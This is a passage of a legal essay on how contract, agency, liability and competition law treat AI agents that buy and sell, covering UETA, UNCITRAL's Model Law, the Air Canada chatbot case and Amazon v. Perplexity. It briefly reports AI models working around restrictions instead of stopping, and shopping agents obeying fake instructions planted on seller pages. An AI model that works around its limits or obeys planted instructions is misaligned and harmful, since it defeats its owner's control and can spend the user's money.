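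The reply is a stronger objection to requiring approval for every purchase than to Mitchell and colleagues' position. An agent with a signed mandate can buy the shoes at three in the morning while its owner still controls the price, the seller and the expiry date. Mastercard's virtual card for agents, introduced in September 2026, similarly lets cardholders cap spending or restrict the agent to certain retailers, and makes approval of each purchase optional. Such agents are semi-autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense.

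The harder disagreement is over agents that write and run code, because their owners can't list in advance what they might do. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on whether its constraints hold. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That is a reason to prefer limits that other companies' systems enforce over limits that depend on the agent's cooperation.

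Businesses already accept some delay when people make payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of the finance chiefs in one survey require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments. A firm could likewise let its agents make small purchases alone and have staff review only the purchases that could do serious damage.

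## Contracts and liability when a program makes the deal, from 1999

A firm that lets its agent buy laptops without review may receive a hundred that nobody wanted. Whether the firm has to pay for them is a question of law, not of how computer science defines an agent. Legislators had to answer it because companies' computers were ordering goods from each other well before language models existed.

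### The electronic agent

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model statute for US states. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that somebody uses to start actions or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

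This definition covers only half of what Wooldridge and Jennings meant by autonomy in 1995, because an electronic agent must operate without intervention but doesn't need to control its internal state. It can either initiate actions or respond to them, and it doesn't have to pursue a goal or respond in time. It doesn't need social ability either, although the drafters' comments mention that electronic agents can interact with each other. Even the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude is probably an electronic agent if it pays people without anyone checking. The breadth makes sense because the drafters wanted to stop people from escaping a contract on the ground that no human had read it.

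In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer receives stock information and sends an order for parts. The supplier's computer confirms the order and ships the goods because the order falls within limits set in advance. Under the Act, the two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Contract law normally requires an intention to make the deal, and the drafters reasoned that this intention comes from programming and using the machines. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. The Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this agreement from their behavior.

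The drafters assumed a program could act only within its preset programming. But they thought programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition. They evidently meant more by "autonomously" than Wooldridge and Jennings did in 1995.

### Purchases that nobody expected

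UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafts model laws for international trade, returned to the subject with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without human review, including systems whose output varies for the same input. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that software has a will of its own.

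If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies under the Model Law. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user can't disown a purchase merely because it was unexpected.

An optional article makes an exception to this rule. The other party can't rely on a program's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a customer tells a program to buy one laptop and it orders 100. The customer had no reason to expect this, and the shop should probably realise that a household doesn't want 100 laptops, so the shop could not insist on payment. If the program orders two, the shop has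 no reason to suspect that the customer didn't expect the order, and the customer would have to rely on some other rule of contract law.

The article might also protect a customer whose program obeys fake instructions on a seller's page, because the seller knows that the customer did not intend the purchase. But as these tricks become better known, a court might decide that the customer should have expected them. The customer would then have to rely on other law, such as the rules against fraud.

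The test becomes harder to apply when the seller also uses a program, because perhaps nobody at the shop saw the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule for establishing what a party knows or intends in such cases. One suggestion was to look at how the party's system was designed and the circumstances in which the party used it. UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges.

### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

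In law, an agent is a person or firm that agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal duties, including loyalty and care. A court can order an estate agent who takes a secret commission to hand it over, and someone who signs a contract without the principal's authority may have to compensate the other side. A program cannot agree to duties and has no money to pay compensation. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality, and the comments to the 1999 Act also call the electronic agent a tool. What the program does therefore counts as the act of a person or firm.

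A human agent who secretly steered a customer towards sellers that pay commission would breach the duty of loyalty. A shopping program has no such duty, so a customer it steered in this way would need a claim against the firm that supplied the program, based on their contract with the firm or on consumer law.

One proposal is to make the program a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A program with its own funds could then pay for the harm it caused. The objection is that its owner would decide how much money to give it. A firm could give a trading program $1,000 and keep the profits, and anyone who lost more than $1,000 would have nobody else to sue for the rest.

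### User, deployer or developer

UNCITRAL separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability for its consequences. Suppose a customer sets a limit of $800, but the program agrees to pay $950 for a laptop worth $600. Attribution probably means the customer owes the seller $950, but it does not settle whether the customer can recover the $350 loss from someone else.

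The case for leaving the loss with the user is that they chose to delegate the purchase and expected to benefit. This rule is also simple for sellers. But users often have little control over how a program works, as UNCITRAL recognises, especially when another company runs it, and a user who set a clear limit had already taken the obvious precaution.

The deployer, the firm that puts the program into service, usually chooses its instructions, tools and checks. It can test the program and spread the cost of occasional failures over many customers. However, a small shop that rents a language model from a large developer can't inspect it and may not know when an update has changed its behaviour. Customers who set up their own agents are both user and deployer, so this proposal still leaves them with the loss.

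One reason to hold developers liable is that they are best placed to correct a fault in the model for everyone. The objection is that a developer doesn't know what instructions and spending powers each customer will give the model, and could end up insuring people against all their bad bargains. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as paying too much for a laptop.

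It seems fairest to make each party pay for failures in the part it controlled, which requires evidence of what failed. A signed spending limit would show that the customer set an $800 cap, but the agent's records would be needed to show whether the deployer's software left the limit out of the context or the model failed to follow it. The Model Law leaves any claim against a provider to other law, so the contracts between these parties will often determine who pays.

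### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. He bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back. Air Canada then refused him a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

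The British Columbia tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, so it did not depend on whether the chatbot had made a contract. The tribunal found that all five requirements were met: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was misleading, the airline had been careless in making it, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

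Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

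The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Correcting two $10 addition errors in the decision would bring the damages to C$670.88.) As a small-claims ruling, the decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline much, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

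### Amazon's action against Perplexity

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which ran on the company's own site, the program in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is one that customers bring to another company's site. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can browse and buy within a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. It alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke the site's terms. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference.

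Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent from 2016, in which Facebook had told a company called Power Ventures to stay off its site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access it, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their login details.

The same court, the Ninth Circuit, reached a different result in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), when it lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo explains that the judges took "whoever" to mean a person, and regarded the Assistant as a tool the customer uses to access Amazon's computers. They also relied on how the Assistant works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and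 requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entering Amazon's computers.

According to an extract from the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court found that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Under the 1995 definition, a program can rely on a user for its goal and still be autonomous. The servers choose the Assistant's next step, so its reliance on them is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. In Wooldridge's terms, the court put *action* outside the agent. Abel and colleagues had argued that an observer has to choose where an agent's boundary lies, and here the choice has practical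 consequences. If the servers are part of the agent, Perplexity's system selects each step, and the Assistant looks less like a simple tool used by the customer.

The ruling left Amazon free to enforce its site's terms. Amazon unsuccessfully asked the full court to rehear the case. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law instead and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then the case was back in the district court, which had not reached a final decision.

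Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, complaining that it did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could use such details without seeing them. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This wording suggests a drawback for customers in the court's reasoning, because if the agent is only their tool, they may be breaking the site's terms by using it.

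### Rules for programs that deal with consumers

Several existing rules protect people who deal with a business's program. Under the 1999 Act, someone who mistakenly orders ten items instead of one from a seller's electronic agent can cancel if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer has to notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms of sale, but it can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen.

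The right covers only a person's own mistakes. If the shopper's program orders ten laptops instead of one, the drafters class this as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. A shopper who delegates a purchase to a program therefore has less protection under the Act than one who types the order.

Other rules require disclosure. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The EU's AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Neither rule was written for a seller's program that deals only with a shopper's program. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, consumer protection laws still apply, and a business isn't excused for breaking a law merely because an automated system did it.

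### Pricing programs and competition law

In all these cases, the law has to attribute a program's action to a person or firm. Competition law also requires a connection between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". Firms that independently watch each other's prices and keep their own high do not break either rule.

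Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement makes little difference to liability when people made the agreement. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a man who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace with fixing prices with rivals. He had written code that set prices according to their agreement.

The European Court of Justice dealt with a less direct case, *Eturas*, in 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, and its software then applied the cap. Although software set the limit, the court focused on the message. It held that judges could presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, unless the agency had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. But they could not infer that an agency knew of the message merely because the operator had sent it.

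The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues tested exchanged no messages, and nobody had told them to punish a price cut. If two shops used such programs, attribution would make each price the act of the shop that charged it, but it would not turn those separate acts into an agreement. Shops have to publish prices to sell anything, and the law allows their rivals to respond, even if a price cut followed by a retaliatory cut could be called a kind of communication.

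Legislators could ban the high prices themselves instead, but a court would then have to work out what the competitive price should have been, and firms may lawfully charge high prices for other reasons. A ban on programs that respond to rivals' prices would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop a shop from matching a competitor's discount, which often benefits customers.

California's approach is narrower. Since January 2026 its law has prohibited using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another firm to adopt a price the algorithm recommends. The law applies to algorithms that two or more firms use, so it probably wouldn't cover two shops that had each trained their own program. Even an email in which a manager chose a program because it punished price cuts would be evidence only of one firm's intent, not of an agreement with a rival.
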